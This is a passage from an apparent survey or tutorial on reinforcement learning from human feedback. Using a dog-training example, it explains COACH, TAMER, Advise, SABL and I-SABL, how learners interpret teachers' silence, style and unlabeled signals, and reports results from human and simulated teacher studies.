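Suppose the dog is equally likely to go up, down or right at P2, and that each probability is proportional to $e$ raised to the move's score. With $\alpha = 0.5$, praise of +1 for going up raises that move's score by 0.33 and lowers the other two by 0.17 each, so the probability of going up rises from 33% to 45%. If the dog already goes up 95% of the time, the same praise raises the probability only to about 95.2%. Praise of any size makes the action more likely, and silence leaves the probabilities unchanged.

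The signals can differ from the advantage, as long as they average $Q_\pi(s,a) - v(s)$ for each state and action, where $v(s)$ can be any function of the state alone. If the agent also samples its actions from the policy, the updates follow the gradient on average. With a suitable learning rate, the policy then converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

### Late signals and long memories

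For robots, MacGlashan and colleagues added two mechanisms. A delay setting, $d$, assigns each signal to the action from $d$ steps earlier, to allow for reaction time. An *eligibility trace*, $e$, is a fading record of recent actions that lets one signal affect several of them:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}) \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f_t\,e$$

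The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades. On the TurtleBot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the delay was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. Ordinary praise and punishment used $\lambda = 0.95$, which halves an action's share of the credit every 0.45 seconds. Strong praise used $\lambda = 0.9999$, which takes almost four minutes to halve the credit, so a single press could reinforce a whole lesson.

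Traces are harmless on average if the signals are true advantages. Suppose the dog makes a move worth 10 nine times out of ten and a move worth 0 otherwise. Its average is 9, so the advantages are +1 and −9. Weighted by frequency, these sum to zero, so later signals do not systematically favour or penalise earlier moves.

But an owner with only a +1 button and a −1 button would give an average signal of +0.8. A trace passes this surplus back to earlier moves and strengthens habits regardless of merit. Wang reports that some trainers in a pilot study gave feedback so often that it could destabilise learning, and traces can cause this when signals give only the sign of the advantage. Wang suggests giving teachers two kinds of signal, one with a short trace for frequent comments and one with a long trace for judging a longer stretch of behaviour.

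A long trace can also bring back the problem of positive reward cycles. The trace credits each move with the signals that follow it, much as a reward-maximising learner does with a discount factor of $\lambda$. If an owner keeps praising every right step, a COACH dog with $\lambda = 0.9$ would have the same incentive to circle as the reward-maximising dog. The convergence argument covers only the basic update, without delays or traces.

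### Matching the rule to the teacher

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard reward-maximising method, on a simulated grid of eight by five tiles. Reaching the goal gave a reward of +5, and each of six tiles on the direct route gave −1. The simulated teacher used one of three kinds of signal. They ran each combination of algorithm and signal 99 times.

| Teacher's signals | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
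|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own rewards | Learned fastest | Could fail | Poor without a trace, reasonable with $\lambda = 0.9$ |
| Fixed verdicts on actions | Fell into reward cycles | Slightly the best | Also good |
| True advantages | Still failed in 14% of runs after 100 attempts | Never improved in 29% of runs | Best |

COACH could handle feedback that stayed fixed as the learner's behaviour changed because, without an eligibility trace, it favours the move with the highest signal in each state, regardless of where zero lies on the feedback scale. It was also less sensitive than TAMER to missing advantage signals. In Wang's account of the simulations, COACH performed steadily once the teacher commented on at least 30% of moves, while TAMER did not converge below 60%.

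The comparison somewhat favoured COACH. When giving advantage signals, the simulated teacher could read the learner's policy exactly, which no person can do. The comparison also used a simplified version of TAMER that added up signals without the correction for prediction errors described earlier. Zhang and colleagues conclude more broadly from these results that success depends critically on whether the teacher's feedback matches the learner's assumption. They add that the kind of feedback can vary with the task and the teacher, and that instructions can change it.

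### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

In the robot study, the TurtleBot used its camera to recognise a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The trainer sent +1, +4 or −1 from a game controller. The robot learned three behaviours, each as a whole: following the ball, keeping a middle distance from it ("push–pull"), and hiding from it by backing off when it was near and turning away when it was far.

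The trainer built two other behaviours from simpler ones. For "alternate", the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then taught it to do the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot drove back and forth between them. For "cylinder navigation", the trainer used lure training, a technique borrowed from animal trainers. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave the strong praise. After that, the robot could find the cylinder without the ball.

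COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time spent checking them. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. It tended to forget earlier training while learning something new, so the trainer had to repeat feedback. In the alternate task, it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and drifted off course.

MacGlashan and colleagues attribute this forgetting to the way TAMER counts praise against an action when the praise is weaker than it predicted. The same effect made the robot in the earlier example drive off after its trainer praised it for staying still. COACH doesn't predict praise, so the same signal can only make staying more likely. The researchers constructed that example deliberately, but any teacher who gradually reduces praise risks causing a similar problem.

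The study is a qualitative demonstration. A co-author did all the teaching, and deliberately tapered praise and varied its strength to match COACH's assumptions about feedback. The researchers report which behaviours each method learned, but not success rates over repeated trials. The robot also used a variant of the update that changed the preference scores directly, not the exact rule in the convergence argument.

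The lure result is weak evidence about what praise means. TAMER spread credit over actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before a signal, while COACH applied strong praise to actions going back minutes. This difference could explain TAMER's failure even if both methods had interpreted praise the same way.

### Teachers must guess the policy

A teacher would need to see the agent's policy to give true advantage signals, but in practice, as MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge, the teacher has to estimate the policy from the agent's actions. Suppose the dog's policy at P2 gives a 40% chance to going up and 30% each to going down and right, but the dog always makes the most likely move. With the earlier values, the policy has an expected value of 5.5, so going up has an advantage of +4.5. An owner who sees the dog go up every time would reasonably treat this as a settled habit and give feedback of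 0.

The derivation offers some protection against the owner's wrong guesses. If the owner thinks the dog's average is 8 when it is 5.5, every signal at P2 is 2.5 points too low. Because this error is the same for every move, it cancels out on average, provided the dog samples its moves from its policy. A wrong guess about what the dog will do later is more serious because it can change the values the owner assigns to the moves. For example, an owner who wrongly expects the dog to turn into the garden at P4 will undervalue going up from P2.

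Teachers also need to notice when their feedback has worked. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have studied how agents learn from feedback more than whether users can tell that their feedback improved a policy.

Teachers who give fixed verdicts contradict the advantage interpretation, but COACH can still learn from them, as the simulations showed. It has more trouble with the owner who praises any step onto the path. Going up and going down from P2 both earn praise, so the praise doesn't steer COACH towards the one that leads home. A teacher who stays silent out of fatigue does little direct harm, because silence leaves the policy unchanged, but it slows learning if the agent still has something to learn.

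### Deep COACH

The original COACH relied on hand-designed image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended it to learn from raw images in Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, a network trained beforehand on random play compressed the images, so human feedback had to train only a small network that chose the actions.

Deep COACH stored each signal with up to ten recent steps and repeatedly learned from random samples of these records. It also kept the probabilities of different actions close together, so a few signals could change which action was most likely. The agent always took the most likely action, because random moves would have made its behaviour hard for the trainer to judge.

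Two of the researchers taught the agent to find a gold block in a room and to patrol the walls clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals, which is roughly the most a teacher can sensibly give. On the first task, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block consistently within a few attempts. The original COACH, using the same compressed images, sometimes got stuck repeating a single action, and no amount of feedback could change it.

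On the patrol task, Deep COACH circled the room, with occasional lapses that it usually corrected. Deep TAMER stopped frequently and in some trials permanently forgot what it had learned. The trainers gave feedback less often as Deep COACH improved. That fits the advantage interpretation, but the trainers knew the theory and may have taught accordingly. There were also only five trials of the first task and three of the second, after what Arumugam and colleagues describe as prolonged but informal tuning.

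Reusing old signals also conflicts with the advantage interpretation. A +5 for going down at P2 is correct while the dog still tramples the flowers but misleading once it has learned to go up. Deep COACH adjusts stored records for how likely each action has since become, but it does not change the signal, which still compares the action with the agent's old behaviour.

### Evidence from untrained teachers

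Arumugam and colleagues left tests with untrained teachers to future work. Many studies lacked such tests. *GUIDE* (2024), which presents a method for learning from real-time feedback, says that human studies in the field often involve only the designers or fewer than ten people. Research on learning from comparisons has a similar weakness. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

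Wang tested COACH with simulated teachers that made mistakes as often as untrained people had when teaching Wang's own algorithm. That algorithm starts with a list of possible tasks and rules out those that conflict with the feedback. By Wang's count, 4,739 of the people's 14,505 signals (32.7%) were wrong. At that error rate, COACH and TAMER needed far more signals than Wang's algorithm to learn four simple tasks, and neither could learn any of five more complicated ones. Wang's algorithm had the advantage of knowing the map and having all four simple tasks on its initial list.

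Wang counted a signal as wrong if it did not match a fixed judgement of the action, but some of these human "errors" may have been meaningful comparisons with the learner's current behaviour. In a related study, the task was to start at a fridge and stay there, and some people praised the robot for approaching the fridge from elsewhere. That praise is wrong if it is read as a judgement of whether the robot did the task, but reasonable if it is read as a comment on improvement. A simulated teacher that makes errors at random does not capture this information.

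*Pref-GUIDE* offers larger-scale evidence that people's standards change. It uses scores from 50 people who watched agents learn three games for five or ten minutes each. Nearly identical behaviour often received very different scores at different times. The researchers think people reward exploration at first and later expect progress towards the goal. Random inconsistency could also produce these differences, but it alone would not explain why agents learned better when the method compared only scores given within about five seconds of each other, rather than scores from the whole session. A shifting zero point would explain this benefit. The study did not test COACH, and fatigue or a change of mood could also shift a teacher's standards.

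## Silence, teaching styles and signals of unknown meaning

A teacher's habits affect when they stay silent as well as what they praise. When the dog left the garden for the path, its owner gave no response. TAMER, Advise and COACH would learn nothing from that silence, though it can be informative. The move was probably wrong if the owner praises nearly every right move, but probably right if the owner normally responds only to mistakes.

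Recording silence as a 0 does not solve the problem. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014) point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that it is unclear how an agent should respond to a 0. It could keep the action, since 0 is better than −1, or try another that might earn +1.

### How silence becomes evidence

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) describe a teacher with three numbers. The teacher first judges whether the action matches the target policy, and gets this wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. If the action seems right, the teacher stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ and otherwise praises it. If it seems wrong, the teacher stays silent with probability $\mu^-$ and otherwise scolds. This gives the probability of each response:

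| | Praise | Scolding | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right action** | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^+)$ | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^-)$ | $(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$ |
| **Wrong action** | $\varepsilon(1-\mu^+)$ | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^-)$ | $\varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$ |

The two silence probabilities define the teacher's style. A *balanced* teacher usually responds to both right and wrong actions. A *praise-focused* teacher praises right actions and ignores wrong ones, while a *punishment-focused* teacher punishes wrong actions and ignores right ones. An *inactive* teacher rarely responds to either.

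The dog had four possible moves at G1. Suppose that exactly one is right and the dog has no idea which, so going up starts with a 25% chance. Its owner misjudges one move in ten ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) and is praise-focused, with $\mu^+ = 0.1$ and $\mu^- = 0.9$. Silence then follows a right move with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, and a wrong move with probability 0.82. After one silence, Bayes' rule gives

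$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.18}{0.25 \times 0.18 + 0.75 \times 0.82} \approx 0.07.$$

The same silence leads to a different conclusion with each style.

| Owner's style | $\mu^+$ | $\mu^-$ | Chance that going up was right, after one silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 60% |

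The meaning of explicit signals doesn't depend on the owner's style. Praise raises the chance to 75% and a scolding lowers it to about 4% for all three owners, because the factors $1-\mu^+$ and $1-\mu^-$ cancel out. Silence from the praise-focused owner is therefore almost as informative as a scolding. If that owner praised every move that seemed right and never scolded, silence would mean exactly what a scolding means from an owner who responds to everything, and the dog would learn just as much from fewer explicit signals.

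Owners also miss moves. If the praise-focused owner looks away half the time, $\mu^+$ rises to 0.55 and $\mu^-$ to 0.95. One silence then lowers the chance from 25% to 18% instead of 7%. Distraction weakens the evidence but does not reverse it, provided the owner is equally likely to miss right and wrong moves.

### The styles people use

Loftin and colleagues studied human teachers with a simple game. A cartoon dog stood in the middle of a field, and every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points, three on each side of the field. The dog could run up, down, left or right. If the dog ran towards the correct side, it chased the rat away. People could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

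With 12 situations and four possible moves in each, this task needs the 24 bits calculated earlier.

The researchers classified each training session by whether the person responded to more than half of the right moves and whether they responded to more than half of the wrong ones. The table compares two studies of volunteers with three studies of paid workers on Mechanical Turk.

| Style | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
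|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Praise-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Recruitment probably explains much of the difference. Some volunteers came from a university and others from online dog-training groups, including one about positive reinforcement. Dog trainers often prefer rewards because punishment has more unintended side effects. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to be praise-focused. The second study could hardly test this, because only four participants had no such experience. In that study, 62 of 83 sessions began with a praise-focused style, compared with 64 of 144 in the first.

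The paid workers' figures may understate how common the praise-focused style was. They exclude sessions in which the dog learned less than half the task, and some dogs used an algorithm that ignored silence. Praise-focused teachers would have found those dogs harder to train, so the exclusion may have removed more of their sessions than of other teachers'.

Paid workers used similar training styles whether the learner appeared as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. When the dog cried out after punishment, 24% of sessions were praise-focused, compared with 10% to 14% in the standard version. The effect was not statistically significant, but the higher share might reflect sympathy for the dog.

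The four categories are only a rough guide to whether silence is informative. A teacher who ignores 40% of right moves and 5% of wrong ones counts as balanced, but with the same 10% error rate, one silence from this teacher raises the chance that a move was right from 25% to 59%. The owner who looks away half the time would count as inactive, but that owner's silence is still evidence of a mistake.

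Loftin and colleagues also estimated that teachers gave the wrong signal at a rate of 8.5% among volunteers and 3.4% in one of the studies of paid workers. These figures cover only explicit signals, because nobody can tell whether a silence was a mistake. One participant admitted to mixing up the buttons, and another blamed poor timing.

### SABL: learning with an assumed style

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, had already turned the model into two algorithms. The first, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), needs values for $\varepsilon$, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ in advance. It starts with every action equally likely to be right in every situation, then repeats four steps:

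1. It takes the action that is most likely to be right in the present situation.
2. It records the teacher's response. If there are several signals, it keeps only the last, so the teacher can correct a slip.
3. For each possible action, it calculates how likely that response would be if that action were the right one.
4. It multiplies these figures by the current probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1.

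The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that scored praise as +1 and punishment as −1 and chose the action with the highest average score. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as 0, as Cobot did. Of 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog. SABL learned a perfect policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the learner that ignored silence and 19% for the one that counted it as 0. It also took fewer steps on average to learn one.

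But this result does not show that interpreting silence helps, because the researchers set both $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ to 0.1, which made SABL ignore silence too. With those settings, SABL makes the same calculation as the version of Advise that assumes one right action.

SABL's advantage must therefore have come from how it handled explicit signals. One likely reason is that an average doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose a teacher mistakenly scolds the right move once and correctly scolds the other three once each. All four average −1, and scolding a wrong move ten more times leaves its average at −1. SABL keeps lowering the probability of that move, so it eventually returns to the right one. SABL may also have benefited from using only the last signal, because the other learners added up every signal, including mistakes.

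### I-SABL: inferring the style

A designer rarely knows a teacher's style in advance, and a wrong guess can reverse the meaning of silence. The second algorithm, I-SABL (Inferring SABL), estimates the style and the target policy together. For each situation it chooses the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \alpha\,(n_a^+ - n_a^-) + \beta\,n_a^0$$

Here $n_a^+$, $n_a^-$ and $n_a^0$ are the numbers of praises, scoldings and silences that followed action $a$ in that situation. The weight of an explicit signal depends only on the error rate, while the weight of silence depends on the style:

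$$\alpha = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \beta = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-}{\varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-}\right]$$

The average in $\beta$ covers all possible styles, with more weight on those that fit the record. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha$ is about 2.2. If the record clearly points to the praise-focused owner above, $\beta$ is about −1.5, so each silence counts about 70% as much as a scolding. For the punishment-focused owner it is +1.5, and for the balanced owner it is 0.

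Estimating the teacher's style requires knowing which actions were right, which is what the agent is trying to learn. I-SABL handles this with *expectation maximisation*, which alternates between two estimates. It starts with a random guess at the policy and works out which styles would best explain the record if that guess were correct. It then uses those styles to interpret the silences and choose a better policy, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. Explicit signals help the agent estimate the style. Once praise has identified the right action in a few situations, the agent can see how often the teacher stays silent after right and wrong actions there.

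In the second volunteer study, 26 of 43 people finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned a perfect policy in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which again ignored silence. This is the direct evidence that interpreting silence helps. The two algorithms took about equally long to learn half and three-quarters of the task, and I-SABL was significantly faster only at reaching a perfect policy. That fits the theory, since I-SABL has to learn the correct action in some situations before it can use them to infer the trainer's style.

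SABL's success rate fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second. Loftin and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of dog trainers, whose praise-focused style gave SABL fewer signals it could use. They did not run the two averaging learners in the second study, so it is unclear whether those would also have done worse.

### Simulated teachers

Experiments with simulated teachers show more clearly how much a wrong assumption slows learning. Loftin and colleagues placed an agent in a 15 by 15 grid with 48 possible goals and two kinds of obstacle that the teacher might want it to avoid. Combining the goals with the four possible rules about obstacles gave 192 policies. The table shows how many steps the agent took on average to identify the right policy, and how many explicit signals it received along the way.

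| Teacher's style | SABL with the true style | I-SABL | SABL ignoring silence | SABL with a wrong style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 47 steps, 41 signals | 44 steps, 39 signals | Same as with the true style | 66–67 steps, 58–60 signals |
| Praise-focused | 65 steps, 51 signals | 69 steps, 54 signals | 153 steps, 71 signals | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 51 steps, 11 signals | 76 steps, 15 signals | 191 steps, 37 signals | Usually failed |

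For the last two teachers, the wrong style in the final column is the opposite of their own, so the agent takes silence after a mistake as approval, or silence after a right action as criticism. Ignoring silence is much safer, but it more than doubled the number of steps for both teachers.

In the simulation, the punishment-focused teacher gave by far the fewest signals. As the agent improves, it makes fewer mistakes for this teacher to punish, and I-SABL correctly interprets the growing silence as approval. But only 6 of the human volunteers' 227 sessions were punishment-focused.

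These figures are optimistic because the simulated teachers followed the algorithms' model of feedback exactly, with a known error rate of 5%, and the right policy was always on the agent's list.

### Why a shared style is cheap to learn

In most of these tests, I-SABL did almost as well as SABL with the true style, even though I-SABL also had to learn the style. This is because learning the style takes little extra information. Choosing among 192 policies takes 7.6 bits, and choosing among the 576 combinations of those policies with three possible styles takes 9.2 bits. The style adds only 1.6 bits, regardless of the number of policies.

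Those 1.6 bits are added to 24 for the policy in the rat game, and would be added to about 634 in the Mountain Car task described earlier. The number stays small because the teacher uses the same style everywhere, so a response in any situation is evidence about the style in all the others. If the teacher had a separate style for each of the 12 rat positions, the styles would take 19 bits, almost as many as the policy.

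Adding another plausible style to the list also requires little extra information. Some owners in the experiments by Ho and colleagues praised any step onto the path, which none of the three styles describes. Adding a fourth style for them would raise the information needed to identify an owner's style from 1.6 bits to 2. I-SABL doesn't include this style, so it would misinterpret these owners as badly as Advise does.

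The saving also depends on the style staying the same. In the first volunteer study, 85% of sessions had the same style in both halves. The most common change was from praise-focused to balanced, which happened in 10 of the 64 sessions that began praise-focused. One participant explained that they had let early mistakes pass because the dog was new to the task, then punished mistakes once it had learned. This person's silence was a sign of error at first but later meant little, or even approval. I-SABL assumes a single style throughout, so it would have interpreted silence the same way in both periods.

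### Silence in Pac-Man

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) reached an apparently different conclusion about silence. In the study, 26 volunteers judged recorded games of Pac-Man, using one key for correct actions and another for bad ones. On average, they stayed silent 30% of the time. An agent then played 1,000 games, using Advise to combine the recorded feedback with its own experience.

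At first, the volunteers received no instructions about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same games again, mirrored left to right so that people would not recognise them. The table shows the agent's average score over the 1,000 games on each of two boards.

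| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People without instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means criticism | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant approval made their feedback less useful, while telling them it meant disapproval made little difference. The agent did best when programmed to treat silence as approval, even with feedback from people who had been using silence as criticism.

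Cederborg and colleagues identify another explanation for this result besides the apparent one, that people naturally mean silence as approval. The recorded moves were better than random ones, since random play almost always ends in death and some of the recorded games were wins. They checked this by labelling every recorded move "good", and then every one "bad", regardless of what people had said. The agent learned better with the "good" labels. Treating silence as approval therefore steered the agent towards a competent player's moves, whatever the teachers meant.

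The model from the rat game illustrates the same point. Suppose that 80% of the recorded moves were right. After silence from the balanced teacher described earlier, the chance that a move was right is still 80%. A learner that treats this silence as approval will therefore usually be correct, even though the silence provides no information. After silence from the praise-focused teacher, the chance drops to 47%. For an untrained dog, whose moves are right 25% of the time, the same silence would lower the chance to about 7%. To interpret silence, a learner therefore needs to know how good the behaviour already was, as well as the teacher's style.

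The simulated teacher, which produced poor results, based its feedback on one policy that always won. It approved of actions that matched this policy, criticised those that didn't, and stayed silent in situations it had never encountered. It therefore criticised good moves that belonged to other winning strategies. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people gave better feedback because they could recognise several ways to win. Tests with simulated teachers of this kind may therefore underestimate what an agent can learn from people.

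### Reasons for staying silent

Neither study asked teachers why they had stayed silent on a particular move. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) looked at teachers' reasoning more directly in *Teaching is a Process*. They showed 34 people videos of two robots learning, one to clean a room and the other to push a box of medicine across a table. After each of six clips, taken from early, middle and late in training, people wrote how they would help the robot learn better, which produced 204 answers.

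Some people chose not to intervene because they thought the robot had mastered the task. Others stayed silent because they wanted it to explore for itself, either because they thought it should know what to do by now or because they had run out of ideas. The first kind of silence is evidence that the robot is doing well, but the second reveals little about its last action and may even mean that the teacher has given up. A single pair of silence probabilities cannot distinguish these reasons, especially if a teacher's reason changes during training.

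The answers also showed that people sometimes judged a robot against its own past behaviour, as the advantage interpretation assumes, and sometimes against the requirements of the task, as the verdict interpretation assumes. Many wanted to help in ways a praise button doesn't allow, such as adding a sensor or removing some furniture.

Hilpert and colleagues offer their framework as a basis for more realistic simulated teachers but have not yet built one. Their participants described what they would do but did not teach a robot, so the study cannot show how often people stay silent for each reason.

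Teaching style may also depend on whether the robot seems to be learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot was not learning, but its gaze or scripted reactions made it seem to be, and people adapted their teaching in response. If people adjust their silences in the same way, a robot that merely looks more capable could change what silence means. However, Loftin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people gave similar feedback whether or not they thought the agent could learn.

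### Learning what the signals mean

So far, the learner has always known which signals were praise and which were scolding. It may not know this if a teacher uses unfamiliar words or gestures. The usual solution is to fix the signals in advance or to begin with a *calibration* session, in which the teacher gives examples of each signal and the learner is told what they mean. Alternatively, the learner can learn the meanings and the task at the same time.

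The system in *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2011) starts with some known signs and learns the meaning of new ones as it works out the task. In *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions* (Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer, 2013), all the spoken words are unknown at first, and each could be feedback, such as "good" or "bad", or guidance, such as "go left".

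A learner that knows none of a teacher's signals can still work out what they mean if the teacher uses them consistently. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a T-shaped world, which fits onto the dog's grid. Suppose the garden no longer matters, and the owner wants the dog at one end of the top row, either P3 or the house. The owner claps after some moves and whistles after others. The dog knows that one sound means "right" and the other "wrong", but not which is which.

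| Move | Sound | If the goal is the house | If the goal is P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4 right to the house | Clap | Clap means right | Clap means wrong |
| P4 left to P3 | Whistle | Whistle means wrong | Whistle means right |
| G1 up to P4 | Clap | Clap means right | Clap means right |
| G1 down to G3 | Whistle | Whistle means wrong | Whistle means wrong |

If the goal is the house, each sound has the same meaning throughout, but if the goal is P3, a clap means "wrong" in the first row and "right" in the third. The dog can therefore conclude that the owner wants it at the house and that clapping is praise.

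The dog needs both kinds of move to learn the goal and what the sounds mean. The first two moves alone fit either goal, with the sounds meaning opposite things under each. From the last two alone, the dog can learn what the sounds mean but not which goal the owner has in mind.

Grizou and colleagues apply the same idea to noisy signals. For each possible task, their algorithm labels every past signal with the meaning it would have if that task were the right one. It then trains a classifier to predict those labels from the signals, and tests it on signals left out of training. The right task should give the most predictable labels, because a wrong one mixes signals of praise and criticism under the same label. Once the algorithm has identified a task with enough confidence, it reuses the learned meanings for the next task.

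They tested it on brain activity recorded in an earlier experiment, in which people watched a device move towards or away from a goal. The brain responds differently to correct and mistaken movements, but learning to tell the responses apart normally takes 30 to 40 minutes of calibration. In the new test, a simulated agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles, any of which could be the goal, and received the recorded responses as feedback.

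Agents using the new method always identified their first task correctly. Agents that had calibrated on 200 to 400 signals and then stopped updating did so in only 23% to 76% of cases, depending mainly on the quality of the signals. In one run, the new method identified the first task after 85 steps and the second 49 steps later.

The agent was slow to reach a confident decision when signals were hard to tell apart. On artificial data where even a calibrated classifier would have been right less than 60% of the time, it could not reach one within 500 steps. The recordings were also fixed, whereas a real teacher might change their signals if the agent seemed not to understand.

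The agent's choice of moves also mattered. If it headed for the most likely goal, it rarely collected enough evidence to tell the possibilities apart. It learned fastest when it chose moves that reduced its uncertainty about both the task and the signals.

### When consistency is not enough

Some ambiguities remain however long the agent explores. Suppose the dog is in a corridor with a possible goal at each end and can only go left or right. Every move that is correct for one goal is wrong for the other. The hypothesis that the goal is on the left and a clap means praise therefore fits any record of moves and sounds as well as the hypothesis that the goal is on the right and a whistle means praise. Grizou and colleagues list the effect of such symmetries as an open question.

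Extra information, such as how often each signal should occur, can break the symmetry. If exactly one of four moves is right in each situation, an agent that moves at random should receive the sound for "right" about a quarter of the time, so the rarer sound is probably praise. Grizou and colleagues describe a brain-controlled speller that uses the similar fact that exactly one event in six produces the signal it has to detect.

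The method also needs a list of possible tasks. Grizou's thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, assumes that the list is limited and includes the task the teacher has in mind. If that task is missing, the agent may settle on whichever wrong task makes the signals look most consistent.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) states the problem more generally. In each round, the agent sees a situation $x$, chooses an action $a$ and receives feedback $y$, which could be a sound, an image or any other data. A hidden reward $r$ of 0 or 1 records whether the action was good. The agent must learn to earn this reward without seeing it, so it needs an assumption linking the feedback to the reward.

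The original assumption is that feedback depends only on the hidden reward. An owner satisfies it by clapping after good moves and whistling after bad ones, whatever the move and wherever the dog is. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes this so that feedback may also depend on the action:

$$x \perp y \mid a, r$$

This means that once the action and the reward are fixed, the situation has no further effect on the feedback. The owner may now clap for a good move up and whistle for a good move left, but must use the same sound for a good move up on every tile.

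Both assumptions limit how many codes the agent has to learn. In a task with 12 situations and four actions, one code for two sounds takes 1 bit, and a separate code for each action takes 4 bits. If the code could also change with the situation, the agent would have to learn 48 codes, which take 48 bits, twice as many as the policy. Any sequence of claps and whistles would then fit any policy, and the agent could learn nothing from them.

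## Guidance, correction and taking over

The interpretations so far all treat a signal as a response to what the agent has already done, but teachers also try to influence what it does next. When the owner praised the dog for reaching P2, the praise could have been encouragement to keep going up. A teacher can also name a better action, nudge the agent in some direction, or take control.

### Guidance in Sophie's Kitchen

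Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied untrained teachers with a game called Sophie's Kitchen. A virtual robot, Sophie, has to bake a cake using flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. Sophie used Q-learning and treated each teacher signal as a reward between −1 and +1. Teachers could click on an object to show that a signal was about it. The learning algorithm ignored these clicks, but the researchers recorded them to find out what people were trying to communicate.

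The 18 participants were told that they could send feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do. Still, 15 of them rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was on the shelf in front of the robot. An empty bowl on a shelf is not an achievement, so the reward makes sense only as a hint to pick the bowl up. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object Sophie had just used. Many said in interviews that they had been pointing out what to use next.

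A learner that credits such a hint to the previous action can reinforce the wrong action. If the dog steps back from P3 to P2 and the owner calls out warmly to make it turn round, TAMER, Advise and COACH would all treat the call as positive feedback for stepping back.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) then gave teachers a separate way to guide the robot. Before each action, the robot waited briefly for the teacher to point at an object. If the teacher pointed at one, the robot chose at random among the actions involving that object. Otherwise it chose as before. Rewards worked as they had in the first version. At the start of the game, the robot can pick up any of the five objects or move left or right, so pointing at the flour reduces seven options to one.

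With this channel, untrained teachers needed 49% fewer trials and 55% fewer actions to teach the task, because the robot explored better and spent less time on unhelpful actions. *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, recommends that a robot also show its next action, for example by looking at an object, so that the teacher can redirect it before it makes a mistake.

### Encouragement and the bias towards praise

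In the first study, an average of 69.8% of rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when the robot, Sophie, was still doing badly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation that most rewards were positive because Sophie had improved.

They suggest two explanations. People may have wanted to motivate the robot, and several said they believed it would learn better from positive feedback. People may also have given up on punishment because a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to it, which can look as if the agent is ignoring them. The study did not test either explanation. The bias also appeared in the Mountain Car study by Bignold and colleagues, where 66% of the judgements were positive.

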